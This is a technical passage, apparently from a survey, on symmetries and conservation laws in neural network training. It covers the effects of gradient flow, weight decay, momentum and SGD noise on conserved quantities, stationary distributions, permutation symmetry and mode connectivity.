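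If A is antisymmetric, S is a rotation and χ is not closed. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example of 2 × 2 matrices U and V, for which there are four independent choices of A, three symmetric and one antisymmetric. The network therefore has four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws.

### A network with two weights

Let a network compute y = uwx, and let the loss be L = ½(uw − 1)². Its minima form the curve uw = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Gradient flow gives

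du/dt = −(uw − 1)w,  dw/dt = −(uw − 1)u,

and u² − w² stays constant. A run from (2, 0.1) starts with u² − w² = 3.99, so it can only end where this value and uw = 1 hold together. With h = u² − w², the solution is

u² = (h + √(h² + 4))/2.

The run therefore ends near (2.056, 0.486). A run from (1, 0.1) has h = 0.99 and ends near (1.269, 0.788). Both trained networks compute the same function, but each network's weights still determine the value of h it started with.

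A Gibbs distribution would spread over the whole curve. Doubling u and halving w preserves both area and loss, so values of u between 1 and 2 would have the same probability as values between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. Without weight decay, the total probability would be infinite. Gradient flow from a given start converges to one point, which need not be the flattest on the curve. The curvature across the valley at the end of the run is u² + w² = √(h² + 4), which is 4.46 for the run from (2, 0.1), compared with 2 at the balanced minimum (1, 1).

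Conserved quantities divide parameter space into sheets that gradient flow cannot leave. In this example, each sheet is the set of points with a given value of h. If h is positive, the sheet is a hyperbola with two branches, so u never changes sign. The smaller weight can change sign. A run from (2, −0.1) starts on the same branch as the run from (2, 0.1) and ends at the same minimum, but a run from (−2, 0.1) starts on the other branch and ends at (−2.056, −0.486).

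### How many laws there are

A conservation law is useful for SGD if it holds for every dataset, because each minibatch is in effect a different dataset. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) define conservation laws this way and count the independent ones. Two laws are independent if their gradients are not parallel. For example, if h stays constant, so does h², but h² adds no new constraint.

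In a network with D weights, the directions in which gradient flow can move from a point θ, across all possible datasets, span some number of dimensions k. The gradient of any conserved quantity at θ must be perpendicular to all of these directions, so there can be at most D − k independent conservation laws.

There may be fewer independent laws, because combinations of moves can reach new directions. A car cannot slide sideways, but it can get into a parking space by driving forwards and backwards while turning the wheels. Similarly, following one dataset's gradient, then another's, then undoing the first move and then the second can shift the weights in a direction that no single gradient has. This shift is computed with the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. Together, the gradients and all the directions produced by repeated brackets span k̄ dimensions. If k̄ is the same at all nearby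 points, there are exactly D − k̄ independent laws in that neighbourhood.

For the 2 × 2 linear network, D = 8. The product UVᵀ has four entries, so the gradients span four dimensions, which leaves room for at most four laws. The brackets add one more direction, so there are 8 − 5 = 3. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of r units and no biases, the brackets add nothing, and there are exactly r laws. For a linear network with r hidden units, Marcotte and colleagues get

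ρ(2r + 1 − ρ)/2

independent laws, where ρ is the rank of U and V stacked on top of each other, provided that it is as large as possible. If r is no larger than the number of inputs and outputs combined, this equals r(r + 1)/2. In both kinds of network, these are the laws that researchers already knew, so no others remain to be found.

The laws usually remove only a small share of the dimensions. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units, 10 outputs and no biases has 79,400 weights and 100 laws, so each sheet still has 79,300 dimensions. Every sheet contains a set of weights for each function that the network can compute with all units active, because rescaling a unit can give |w|² − |a|² any value without changing the function. The laws therefore rule out ergodic exploration of the weights but do not stop gradient flow from reaching any particular function.

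They can still affect how training moves between functions. In the two-weight example, the product p = uw follows

dp/dt = −√(h² + 4p²) (p − 1).

At p = 0.2, a run with h = 3.99 learns about ten times as fast as a balanced run with h = 0. In a model with more weights, the conserved values can change the direction of movement as well as its speed. If several functions fit the data, the conserved values can therefore influence which one training finds.

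In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extended the count to residual networks (ResNets) and transformers. A ResNet consists of blocks that each add their output to their input. This addition does not change how the output depends on the weights, so a block has the same laws with or without it. In a block with two convolutional layers, each hidden channel has one law, which is that the squared sizes of its incoming and outgoing filters change by the same amount. For a single attention head, the query–key and value–output laws are the only ones under mild conditions on rank. A head of size 64 has 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 laws of each kind. In a transformer of width 768, that makes 4,160 laws for the head's 196,608 weights, or about 2%.

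The conservation laws of a block still hold when the block is part of a deep network. Conversely, Marcotte and colleagues proved that any law of the network that involves only one block's weights is also a law of that block in isolation. They also found no laws that link the last layer of one ResNet block to the first layer of the next. Laws that involve several blocks are harder to rule out, but a numerical search found none in a two-block ResNet with more than one input. Extra laws can appear when there is only one input.

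Their analysis omitted the normalization layers of transformers and left open whether the known laws are complete for attention with several heads. Nguyen and Montúfar have since proved that the laws are complete for such attention near typical parameter settings. Their proof also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. For these heads, the sum of the query terms QᵀQ minus the shared key term KᵀK stays constant.

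### Weight decay, momentum and Adam

Weight decay adds a pull −λθ towards the origin. The gradient still contributes nothing to the change in a quadratic conserved quantity h, so

dh/dt = −2λh,  h(t) = h(0)e^(−2λt).

Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that every conservation law under weight decay is a law of plain gradient flow with this kind of time dependence added. The sheets are no longer permanent, and all of them shrink towards h = 0, though this can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, weight decay alone takes 50,000 steps to reduce h by a factor of e (about 2.7). With λ = 0.005, it takes only 1,000 steps.

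Momentum changes the laws more fundamentally. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, showed that they now depend on time and velocity as well as position. In the two-weight example with friction γ, let q = u(du/dt) − w(dw/dt), which is half the rate of change of u² − w². The loss terms cancel as before, but

dq/dt = (du/dt)² − (dw/dt)² − γq.

u² − w² starts to change whenever the two weights move at different speeds. At high friction, q stays small and u² − w² is still approximately conserved.

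Training with momentum does have a Lagrangian, e^(γt)(½|v|² − L), where v is the velocity, so Noether's theorem applies. But a symmetry now has to preserve both the loss and the speed. Stretching U while shrinking V changes the speed, whereas rotating both does not. The antisymmetric matrices A, which gave no laws under gradient flow, therefore supply the laws under momentum:

e^(γt) [tr(AᵀUᵀ dU/dt) + tr(AᵀVᵀ dV/dt)] = constant.

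The bracket is an angular momentum like the one that Energy Conserving Descent conserves, except that friction makes it decay exponentially.

If r is small enough, a linear network with r hidden units has r(r + 1)/2 conservation laws under gradient flow and r(r − 1)/2 under momentum. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has r under gradient flow and none under momentum, because rotating its hidden units into one another changes the function. The momentum laws also preserve less information about the starting point, since the angular momentum is zero for any initial weights if training starts from rest.

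In their 2025 paper, Marcotte and colleagues also studied a simplified version of Adam that uses the full dataset and no averaging over past gradients. Each weight then moves at the same speed, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient:

dθ/dt = −sign(∇L).

The gradient is still perpendicular to χ, but its vector of signs generally is not. For two-layer linear networks and attention layers, their numerical search found no conservation laws except in a linear network with a single input, hidden unit and output, where |u| − |w| stays constant. From (2, 0.1), both weights grow at the same rate until uw = 1 near (2.329, 0.429), a different point on the curve from the one that gradient flow reaches. The full Adam algorithm averages past gradients, so the search suggests but does not prove that the laws fail there too.

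### How well the laws hold in real training

Finite steps break the laws slightly. In the two-weight example, one step of gradient descent multiplies u² − w² by exactly

1 − η²(uw − 1)².

At η = 0.1, a run from (2, 0.1) changes u² − w² from 3.990 to about 3.951. The run ends at (2.047, 0.489), close to the gradient flow endpoint. At η = 0.01, u² − w² ends at about 3.987.

The error is small because the first-order change in h is −ηχ · g, where g is the minibatch gradient, and this is zero for every minibatch. Only the second-order change remains. Adding it up over k steps, Marcotte and colleagues obtained the bound

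E|h(θₖ) − h(θ₀)| ≤ ½C_h C_L Σ ηᵢ²,

where C_h limits the curvature of h and C_L limits the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. At a constant learning rate, the bound grows as η²k. For a fixed training time ηk, halving η therefore halves it. If C_h = 2 and C_L = 1, then 10,000 steps at η = 0.01 can change h by at most 1 on average.

Under a classical decaying schedule, the sum of the squared learning rates is finite, so the total drift stays bounded. The least justified assumption is the bound on gradient length. Theory does not guarantee one for deep networks, so Marcotte and colleagues estimated the bound in their experiments.

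They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.005, and tracked the difference between the squared sizes of two consecutive convolutional layers. Over ten runs at each learning rate, the relative error grew at a rate roughly proportional to η², consistent with the bound. They found the same scaling for the query and key matrices of a transformer trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps, which is enough to confirm the scaling at the start of training but gives little evidence about a full run.

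Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small language model for much longer, using 20,000 steps of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. The model had six layers, each with six attention heads, and learned to predict characters in a collection of Shakespeare's plays. For each difference of two matrices that gradient flow conserves, they also tracked the sum of the two matrices as a control. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially for queries and keys, so the conservation laws had a visible effect even while the model learned. In two of the layers, however, the difference for the value and output matrices drifted less than the sum only for the first 5,000 steps.

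An earlier study dealt with broken laws by calculating how they change. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, included both weight decay and finite steps. For a ReLU unit, their equation is

dh/dt = −2λh + η(|g_in|² − |g_out|²),

where g_in and g_out are the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights. For weights that feed a normalized unit, each step is perpendicular to the weights and so makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem:

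d|θ|²/dt = −2λ|θ|² + η|g|².

The length settles when weight decay cancels this growth. The weights then rotate by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, or roughly a quarter of a degree for η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴.

Kunin and colleagues tested these equations on VGG-16, with and without batch normalization. They trained it for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 256. In their plots, the calculated curves nearly match the measured ones. With batch normalization, the equations cover 12,751 combinations of weights, while the network's convolutional layers alone contain about 14.7 million weights.

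Only the sums of weights before the softmax can be calculated in advance, because they decay as e^(−λt). The other two equations need the gradient lengths recorded during the same run. Their close fit confirms which effects change the conserved quantities, but they cannot forecast the final values from the initial weights.

With momentum, the sums before the softmax behave like a weight on a spring with friction. At β = 0.9, the friction is strong enough to prevent oscillation, and the curves match those without momentum once time is rescaled. At β = 0.99, the sums visibly oscillate, as the theory predicts. Momentum therefore breaks the exact conservation laws of gradient flow, but the quantities that were conserved can still change slowly and predictably at ordinary settings.

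## How minibatch noise selects a point on a symmetry orbit

Gradient flow never leaves the sheet on which it starts. In SGD, minibatch noise moves the weights along each symmetry orbit, the set of settings that a symmetry connects, but only indirectly, because minibatch gradients have no component along the orbit. The movement is a steady drift, and for rescaling symmetries it leads to one particular point. If the noise instead pushed the weights back and forth along the orbit, much as collisions in a gas pass energy between particles that would otherwise keep their own, SGD would in time visit all of it.

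### The two-weight network with noise

Take the network y = uwx again, but with random errors in the labels, so that different examples pull the product uw in different directions. Let a be the derivative of a minibatch's loss with respect to uw. By the chain rule, the gradient is aw for u and au for w, so one step of SGD is

u → u − ηaw,  w → w − ηau.

Squaring both gives

u² → u² − 2ηa·uw + η²a²w²,
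w² → w² − 2ηa·uw + η²a²u².

The middle terms contain the random sign of a, but they are identical and cancel in the difference:

u² − w² → (1 − η²a²)(u² − w²).

Only a² remains, so every minibatch shrinks the difference, whichever way it pushes the weights (unless the step is very large). The average of a² is the square of the mean derivative plus C₀/S, where C₀ is the variance of the derivative over single examples. At the bottom of the valley the mean derivative is zero. The difference then shrinks by a fraction η²C₀/S per step on average, or in units of training time

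d(u² − w²)/dt = −T C₀ (u² − w²), with T = η/S.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) derives this equation from the continuous approximation of SGD. In that approximation, the random term cancels because a single random number drives both weights.

The drift can also be explained geometrically. Each gradient is tangent to the hyperbola on which u² − w² is constant, and a straight step along the tangent in either direction leaves the hyperbola on the same side. From the minimum at (2.056, 0.486), steps with ηa = 0.1 and ηa = −0.1 lead to (2.007, 0.280) and (2.105, 0.692). Both points have u² − w² ≈ 3.95, down from 3.99. The gradient then returns the weights to the valley, slightly closer to the balanced minimum at (1, 1).

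The difference takes S/(η²C₀) steps to shrink by a factor of e. With η = 0.1, S = 100 and C₀ = 1, that is 10,000 steps, whereas the loss settles within about ten. At η = 0.01, it is a million steps. This may help explain why the conservation laws were still visible in Nguyen and Montúfar's language model after 20,000 training steps at that learning rate.

Noise of equal strength in all directions, as in Langevin training, instead makes u² − w² spread randomly. Suppose that u and w receive independent kicks, each with variance Tc per unit of time. On average the kicks increase u² and w² equally, so u² − w² has no drift, but the random terms no longer cancel. Near (1, 1), the variance of u² − w² grows by 8Tc per unit of time. With T = 0.001 and c = 1, its standard deviation reaches about 2.8 in the same 10,000 steps, and the spreading speeds up farther along the valley.

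Ziyin and colleagues simulated all three cases with normally distributed inputs and noisy labels. Gradient descent conserved u² − w². Adding Gaussian noise made this quantity wander ever farther from its initial value, while SGD drove it to zero. After 500 steps, the cloud of points from SGD was stationary and widest across the valley, while the cloud from Gaussian noise was widest along the valley and still growing.

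### The law of balance in larger networks

For a ReLU unit, let u contain the incoming weights and the bias, and w the outgoing weights. Let C_u and C_w be the covariances of the gradients for u and w. The general law of balance is

d(|u|² − |w|²)/dt = T (tr C_u − tr C_w).

The side with the noisier gradients grows relative to the other, which reduces its gradient noise. Multiplying u by s and dividing w by s divides the total noise in the gradient for u by s² and multiplies that for w by s². The two are equal at exactly one positive s, given by s⁴ = tr C_u/tr C_w. For example, if the gradients for u are 16 times as noisy as those for w, doubling u and halving w makes both equal to 4 times the original noise for w. If one side has no noise, the balance point lies at infinity.

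Ziyin and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with random errors in all its outputs has a finite balance point for each unit that is active on some inputs. They then used noisy labels to train a network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and 20 outputs to reproduce its inputs. The two noise terms became equal, but the sizes of the two layers became only approximately equal, which is consistent with the general law.

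In their 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues extended the result to every symmetry whose conserved quantity h is quadratic. The drift is then

dh/dt = (T/2) tr(C∇²h).

Noise in directions where h curves upward raises h, and noise in directions where it curves downward lowers it. Moving along the orbit towards higher h weakens the first effect and strengthens the second. The drift in h therefore changes sign at most once and always pushes h towards the point where the drift is zero, which they call a noise equilibrium. They prove that each orbit has exactly one such point, possibly at infinity, unless the drift is zero along the whole orbit. The equilibrium may shift as the other weights change. They prove that h catches up with it if the shift behaves like a random walk with constant drift and the noise never becomes too weak.

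In matrix factorization, where the output is UVᵀx, the noise equilibrium has an explicit form. Suppose that the network has reached the global minimum, that the label errors are independent of the inputs, and that there is no weight decay. Let Σₓ and Σ_ε be the covariances of the inputs and the label errors, each divided by its trace. At equilibrium,

VᵀΣₓV = UᵀΣ_εU.

If both covariances are the same in all directions, this becomes VᵀV/d_in = UᵀU/d_out, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, |V|² is 100 times |U|², whereas weight decay would make the two norms equal. In the two-weight network, noise and weight decay both reduce u² − w² to zero, but in larger networks they can lead to different points on the orbit.

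The 2024 paper tests this on a linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs. After SGD, the matrices on the two sides of the equilibrium condition nearly matched entry by entry. Gradient descent from the same initial weights ended more than an order of magnitude away from the prediction. The prediction also worked for small tanh networks, although they have no exact symmetry of this kind. The two matrices were also very similar with ReLU and two other activation functions. All these tasks used synthetic data, with noise that does not fade during training.

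The noise equilibrium need not be the flattest point on the orbit. In the two-weight network, the curvature falls from 4.46 to 2 as the weights drift from (2.056, 0.486) to (1, 1), but in the matrix factorization experiments, SGD moved to flatter solutions for some input distributions and to sharper ones for others. Explanations in which gradient noise always leads to flat minima therefore cannot be right in general.

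### Unequal probability and memory of the start

Ziyin and colleagues describe the law of balance as a loss of ergodicity, because SGD does not reach all solutions of equal loss with equal probability. The law shows that equal volumes at equal loss need not have equal probability. This does not rule out ergodicity, because an ergodic process can have any invariant measure, including one concentrated on a single point of each orbit. In the two-weight network, SGD ends up on the lines u = w and u = −w, which have zero area, so a Gibbs distribution gives them zero probability. The 2025 paper concludes that SGD cannot sample from a Bayesian posterior over the weights when the loss has such symmetries.

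The same drift makes the end point of training depend less on the starting point. Runs from (2, 0.1) and (1, 0.1) end at different points under gradient flow, but both approach the balanced minimum under SGD with noisy labels. Results from the 2024 paper show this in larger models. In a deep linear network trained on handwritten digits without weight decay, the intermediate layers reached the same size whether they started with equal or random sizes. In a small matrix factorization problem, two standard initialization schemes led to the same final curvature.

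But its conclusion that SGD converges to "initialization-independent solutions" is too strong, because the theorem covers symmetries that stretch one set of weights and shrink another, but not rotations. In matrix factorization, if U and V satisfy the equilibrium condition, so do UR and VR for any rotation R. The initial weights can still influence which of these solutions training reaches.

SGD can also preserve the signs of some combinations of weights. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies u + w by 1 − ηa and u − w by 1 + ηa, so neither quantity can change sign unless a step is large enough to make one of these factors negative. If x and y are positively correlated and the noise is not too strong, u − w shrinks to zero. Runs then fluctuate around (1, 1) if u + w started positive and around (−1, −1) if it started negative. SGD has a separate invariant measure for each case, so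 it is not strictly ergodic here, although both minima give the same function.

The drift also lasts only as long as the noise. If a network interpolates its data, the noise vanishes at the minimum, and much of the initial difference may remain when the drift stops. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant to large language models because the available training text far exceeds the number of weights. It is still relevant to networks with surplus weights, such as many image classifiers.

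### An exactly solved network

Few models of SGD have an exact formula for their stationary distribution. Ziyin and colleagues found one for linear networks with a single input x and a single output vx, where v is the sum of the products of the weights along separate chains. The loss is (vx − y)², without the earlier factor of ½. With one hidden layer, v = Σuᵢwᵢ, and the law of balance makes |uᵢ| = |wᵢ|, which leaves an equation for v alone.

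Let β₁ and β₂ be the averages of x² and xy, and let g(v) be the variance of x(vx − y) over the examples, which measures the gradient noise. If β₂ is positive, the density for v > 0 is

p(v) ∝ v^(−3/2) g(v)⁻¹ exp(−(1/(2T)) ∫₁ᵛ (β₁s − β₂)/(s g(s)) ds).

The formula does not depend on the number of hidden units. It differs from a Gibbs distribution because the noise changes with v and vanishes at v = 0, where all the weights are zero.

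Suppose y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent standard normal variables. The loss is lowest at v = 1, and g(v) = 2v² − 4v + 3. As T goes to zero, the most probable v approaches 1, but at T = 0.05 it is about 0.89. SGD is therefore biased towards a smaller v even though its gradients are correct on average.

Stronger noise changes the shape of the distribution. Near zero, p(v) behaves like v raised to the power β₂/(2T Var(xy)) − 3/2, and in this example Var(xy) = 3. Below T = 1/9, the density falls to zero at v = 0. Between 1/9 and 1/3, it becomes infinite there, although most of the probability can still lie elsewhere. Above the critical value

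T_c = β₂/Var(xy) = 1/3,

the total would be infinite, and the only stationary distribution puts all the probability at v = 0. The network then learns nothing.

The collapse happens because SGD multiplies small weights by a random factor at each step. Suppose the factor alternates between 1.6 and 0.5. It averages 1.05, but each pair of steps multiplies the weights by 0.8. Random variation can therefore shrink the weights to zero even when the average gradient would make them grow.

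In the example, T = 1/3 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.33 with one example per minibatch, or 33 with a hundred. The continuous approximation is unreliable at such large learning rates. Correcting for finite steps lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/4 even with one example per minibatch. But if the label errors have a standard deviation of 10, T_c is about 0.01, or a learning rate of about 0.1 with ten examples per minibatch. The transition therefore matters mostly for small batches and very noisy labels.

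As T approaches T_c, the spread of v shrinks to zero, even though a higher T means more noise. Ziyin and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small tanh network, whose fluctuations vanished before training became unstable. When they trained only the input weights, those weights instead grew as training lost stability. Here too, treating the learning rate as a temperature gives the wrong prediction.

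The product uᵢwᵢ of a balanced hidden unit cannot change sign, because both the gradient and its noise are zero when uᵢ = wᵢ = 0. If x and y are positively correlated, a balanced unit with a negative product shrinks towards zero and stays there. The network therefore never settles on a negative v. In plain linear regression, where SGD adjusts v directly, noise can make v negative.

The outcome in this model also depends partly on the initial weights. If all the weights start at zero, they stay at zero, so the stationary distribution is not unique. With one hidden layer, each minibatch multiplies all balanced units with the same sign by a common factor, so the ratios between their contributions to v never change. With more hidden layers, these contributions become equal. Depth also affects the function, because with D hidden layers the probability density of v falls as v^(−5 + 3/(D + 1)) for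 large v, whatever the data or the noise level.

In deep linear networks with several inputs and outputs, label noise again determines whether any spread remains. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* approximates the stationary distribution of each independent component of the learned matrix separately, assuming detailed balance. The strength of each component converges to a single value unless there is label noise, in which case it has a unique smooth distribution around the best value. In an experiment without label noise, SGD ended exactly at the correct strength of the first component. Gaussian noise left a spread, which was wider when the noise was equally strong in all directions.

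### Weights whose length does not matter

For weights that feed a normalization layer, the orbit is a ray from the origin. Since every finite step increases the norm of these weights, their noise equilibrium lies at infinity. When Ziyin and colleagues (2024) trained two small normalized networks, the total norm of the weights kept growing with SGD but stayed constant with full-batch gradient descent.

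The growth slows down because gradients are inversely proportional to the length r of the weights. If a typical minibatch gradient has length G at r = 1, one step adds η²G²/r² to r². After k steps,

r⁴ ≈ r₀⁴ + 2η²G²k,

where r₀ is the initial length. The effective learning rate for the direction is η/r², which eventually falls as 1/(G√(2k)), whatever η is. With G = 1, it is about 0.01 after 5,000 steps. Without weight decay, such a network therefore lowers its own learning rate, even if the schedule keeps η constant. By the earlier estimate of crossing times, the expected number of barrier crossings over an endless run is then finite, so the direction eventually stays in one basin. The weights themselves have no stationary distribution, because their length keeps growing.

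Weight decay can halt this growth and so makes a stationary distribution possible. Itin derives the exact balance for finite steps. Let γ = ηλ, and let each step first multiply the weights by 1 − γ and then subtract ηg, where g is the minibatch gradient. In a stationary state, the average of r² does not change, which requires

(2γ − γ²) E[r²] = η² E[|g|²].

For small γ and constant G, r⁴ settles at about ηG²/(2λ). With η = 0.1, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and G = 1, r settles at about 3.2 whatever its initial value, and the gap between r⁴ and its settled value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ) = 5,000 steps. The effective learning rate settles at √(2ηλ)/G, or 0.01 in this example. Weight decay thus keeps the direction moving, whereas in an ordinary network it mainly limits the size of the weights.

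Itin also shows that only the product ηλ affects the direction. Multiplying η by α, dividing λ by α and multiplying the initial weights by √α gives the same direction at every step for the same minibatches, with weights √α times as long. This holds exactly, even with momentum, as long as the settings for any weights without the symmetry stay the same.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?*, modeled the gradient noise as equally strong in all directions. In their ideal-gas analogy, weight decay corresponds to pressure and r²/2 to volume. According to Itin, the ideal-gas law with a fixed noise strength fails in their networks because the noise varies with ηλ. But a relation linking changes in the weights' entropy to changes in η and λ held to within about 3% in a ResNet-18. Itin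 derives this relation from the rescaling alone, without assuming a Gibbs distribution or detailed balance, so the agreement is not evidence of thermal equilibrium. In a small model with two coupled groups of weights, both groups satisfied the length balance exactly while probability still circulated between them.

In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, the two sides of the length balance agreed closely, with a median ratio of 1.004 over the 114 runs that learned. The continuous approximation was less accurate. In a small ResNet-18, r² exceeded the approximation's prediction by 4–9% when ηλ was at most 10⁻⁴, and by 19–45% when ηλ was between 0.002 and 0.005. One reason is that finite steps increase the variance in a direction of curvature h by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). The measured variances followed this formula until ηh reached about 1. Closer to the stability limit at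 ηh = 2, they were about half as large as predicted.

Itin then varied η by a factor of 100 at fixed ηλ. After correction for the expected rescaling, the values of r² agreed to within 4.3%, so the length of the weights no longer depended on its initial value. But these runs all used the same random seed. For SGD with and without momentum, runs that differed only in their seed gave values of r² that differed by 3–10%, far more than the statistical error of 0.1–1%, even though most lasted between 200,000 and a million steps. Itin leaves open whether the runs were too short to reach equilibrium or different initial weights lead to different stationary states.

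## Permutation symmetry and subspaces that trap training

Swapping the biases and all the incoming and outgoing weights of two units in a hidden layer doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of n distinct units therefore has n! equivalent copies of each solution. For 100 units, that is about 10¹⁵⁸ copies, and with several hidden layers the counts for each layer multiply. A run of a million steps visits at most a million points, so it can reach no more than about one in 10¹⁵² of these copies.

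Relabelling the units in a layer turns any SGD run into another equally likely run. If SGD had a single invariant measure, every relabelled copy of a network would have the same probability under that measure, and all units in a layer would have the same time averages. Suppose that two units reach incoming weights of 1 and 3. An ergodic run would keep swapping these values, so each weight would average 2. In a real run, the weights stay near 1 and 3, and which unit gets which value depends on the initial weights.

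This failure of ergodicity need not affect the network's function. The outputs and the loss do not depend on how the units are labelled, so their averages over one copy equal their averages over all copies. Physicists likewise count all N! arrangements of a gas of N identical molecules as one state. Treating all copies of a network as one leaves a weaker claim, that SGD is ergodic up to permutation. This claim can still fail, because solutions that are not copies of each other may lie in separate basins.

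### Aligning separately trained networks

To test whether two trained networks share a basin up to permutation, researchers reorder the units of one to match the other and measure the loss on the straight line between them. The barrier between the weights θₐ and θ_b is the largest value of

L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θₐ) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)]

for λ between 0 and 1. The order of the units matters a great deal here. Halfway between the weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) lies (2, 2), where the two units are identical, so a network can have a barrier even to its own copy.

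Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that SGD solutions probably have no loss barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms for aligning networks. One of them, weight matching, searches for the ordering of one network's units that brings its weights closest to the other's. If one network has weights (1, 3) and the other (2.9, 1.1), swapping the second network's units reduces the squared distance from 7.22 to 0.02.

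Ainsworth and colleagues used Git Re-Basin to connect two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and argued that loss landscapes often contain nearly a single basin up to permutation. However, they also gave a counterexample, and the method needed very wide networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that ResNet-20 had to be 32 times as wide as usual and VGG-16 four times as wide.

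According to *BUMP* (2026), Theus and colleagues were the first to connect transformers, in 2025, using a broader class of symmetries that includes permutations. For mixture-of-experts networks, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found that permutations were enough. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes removing the symmetry instead, by holding some weights of each unit fixed so that the units are no longer interchangeable. Separately trained networks of this kind had low barriers without alignment, which supports the idea that permutations cause much of the barrier in ordinary networks.

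In a linear network with two square, invertible weight matrices, the minima form two disconnected pieces, one for each sign of the first matrix's determinant. Swapping two hidden units changes the sign, which moves the network from one piece to the other. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this fact to prove that all the minima are connected up to permutation, though by curved paths instead of straight lines.

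Most alignment experiments compare only two networks at a time. For all networks to share a single basin, each would need one permutation that connects it to all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier experiments had not shown this. It found, however, that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that even between two aligned two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier falls, rises and then falls again as width increases.

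Ito and colleagues raise the more basic problem that very wide networks have low barriers even without alignment. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost at the midpoint between two networks, averaged over three pairs.

| Network and data | Width | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST clothing | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
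| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied too much between pairs to show that alignment does harm. But shuffling the units at random before averaging also left accuracy high, so the low barriers do not depend on matching units.

The reason lies in what averaging does to each layer. If the two networks have weight matrices Wₐ and W_b and activations zₐ and z_b, the averaged layer computes

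½(Wₐ + W_b) · ½(zₐ + z_b) = ¼(Wₐzₐ + W_bz_b + Wₐz_b + W_bzₐ).

In very wide networks, each weight matrix responds to relatively few directions, and the other network's activations hardly overlap with them, so the last two terms nearly vanish. If the ReLUs also act almost additively on the two remaining signals, the merged network behaves like an ensemble that sums both networks' outputs. Its outputs are too small, which raises the loss without changing the predicted class, so Ito and colleagues rescaled them before measuring loss barriers. With weaker weight decay, the weight matrices respond to more directions and the effect disappears.

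A low barrier between very wide networks is weak evidence that they found the same solution, because averaging the weights of two different solutions can also give a low loss. A low barrier also doesn't show that a single training run would ever move from one network to the other.

### Subspaces that SGD cannot leave

Weight settings with two identical units, like the midpoint (2, 2), matter for another reason. Identical units receive identical gradients from every minibatch, so they stay identical for the rest of training. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves a general version of this for every symmetry that acts as a mirror reflection. Let θ lie on the mirror, and let n be a direction perpendicular to it. The loss ℓ on any example is the same at equal distances on either side:

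ℓ(θ + sn) = ℓ(θ − sn).

Differentiating at s = 0 gives n · ∇ℓ = −n · ∇ℓ, so n · ∇ℓ = 0. Neither the full gradient nor the gradient noise has a component perpendicular to the mirror. Weight decay has none either, because a reflection doesn't change the length of the weight vector.

A dead unit, whose bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights are all zero, is trapped in a similar way if its activation function is zero at zero. The gradients for its outgoing weights are proportional to its activation, which is zero, and the gradients for its bias and incoming weights are proportional to its outgoing weights, which are also zero.

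In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) count these subspaces. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has 200 subspaces with a dead unit and 9,900 with a pair of identical units. Within each subspace, SGD in effect trains a smaller network. In the extreme case, every hidden unit is dead and only the output biases still change. As in the exactly solved linear network, the invariant measure is unique only if every run ends in this useless state.

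A random initialization almost never lies exactly in one of these subspaces, so they can trap training only if it moves towards them. Weight decay encourages this, because replacing the weight vectors a and b of two units by their average reduces the total squared length of the weights by ½|a − b|². Ziyin also proves that strong enough weight decay puts every minimum in the subspace, but the proof uses enough weight decay to make the whole loss convex, which is far from normal training.

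### How noise can make a subspace attractive

Gradient noise can also draw the weights towards a subspace, even if the average loss falls away from it. Let z be a small distance from the subspace in a single perpendicular direction, and let h be the curvature of the minibatch loss in that direction. One step of SGD gives

z → (1 − ηh)z,

where h varies from one minibatch to the next. If the average of h is negative, the subspace lies on a ridge of the average loss. The average of z then grows by a factor of 1 − ηE[h] > 1 per step.

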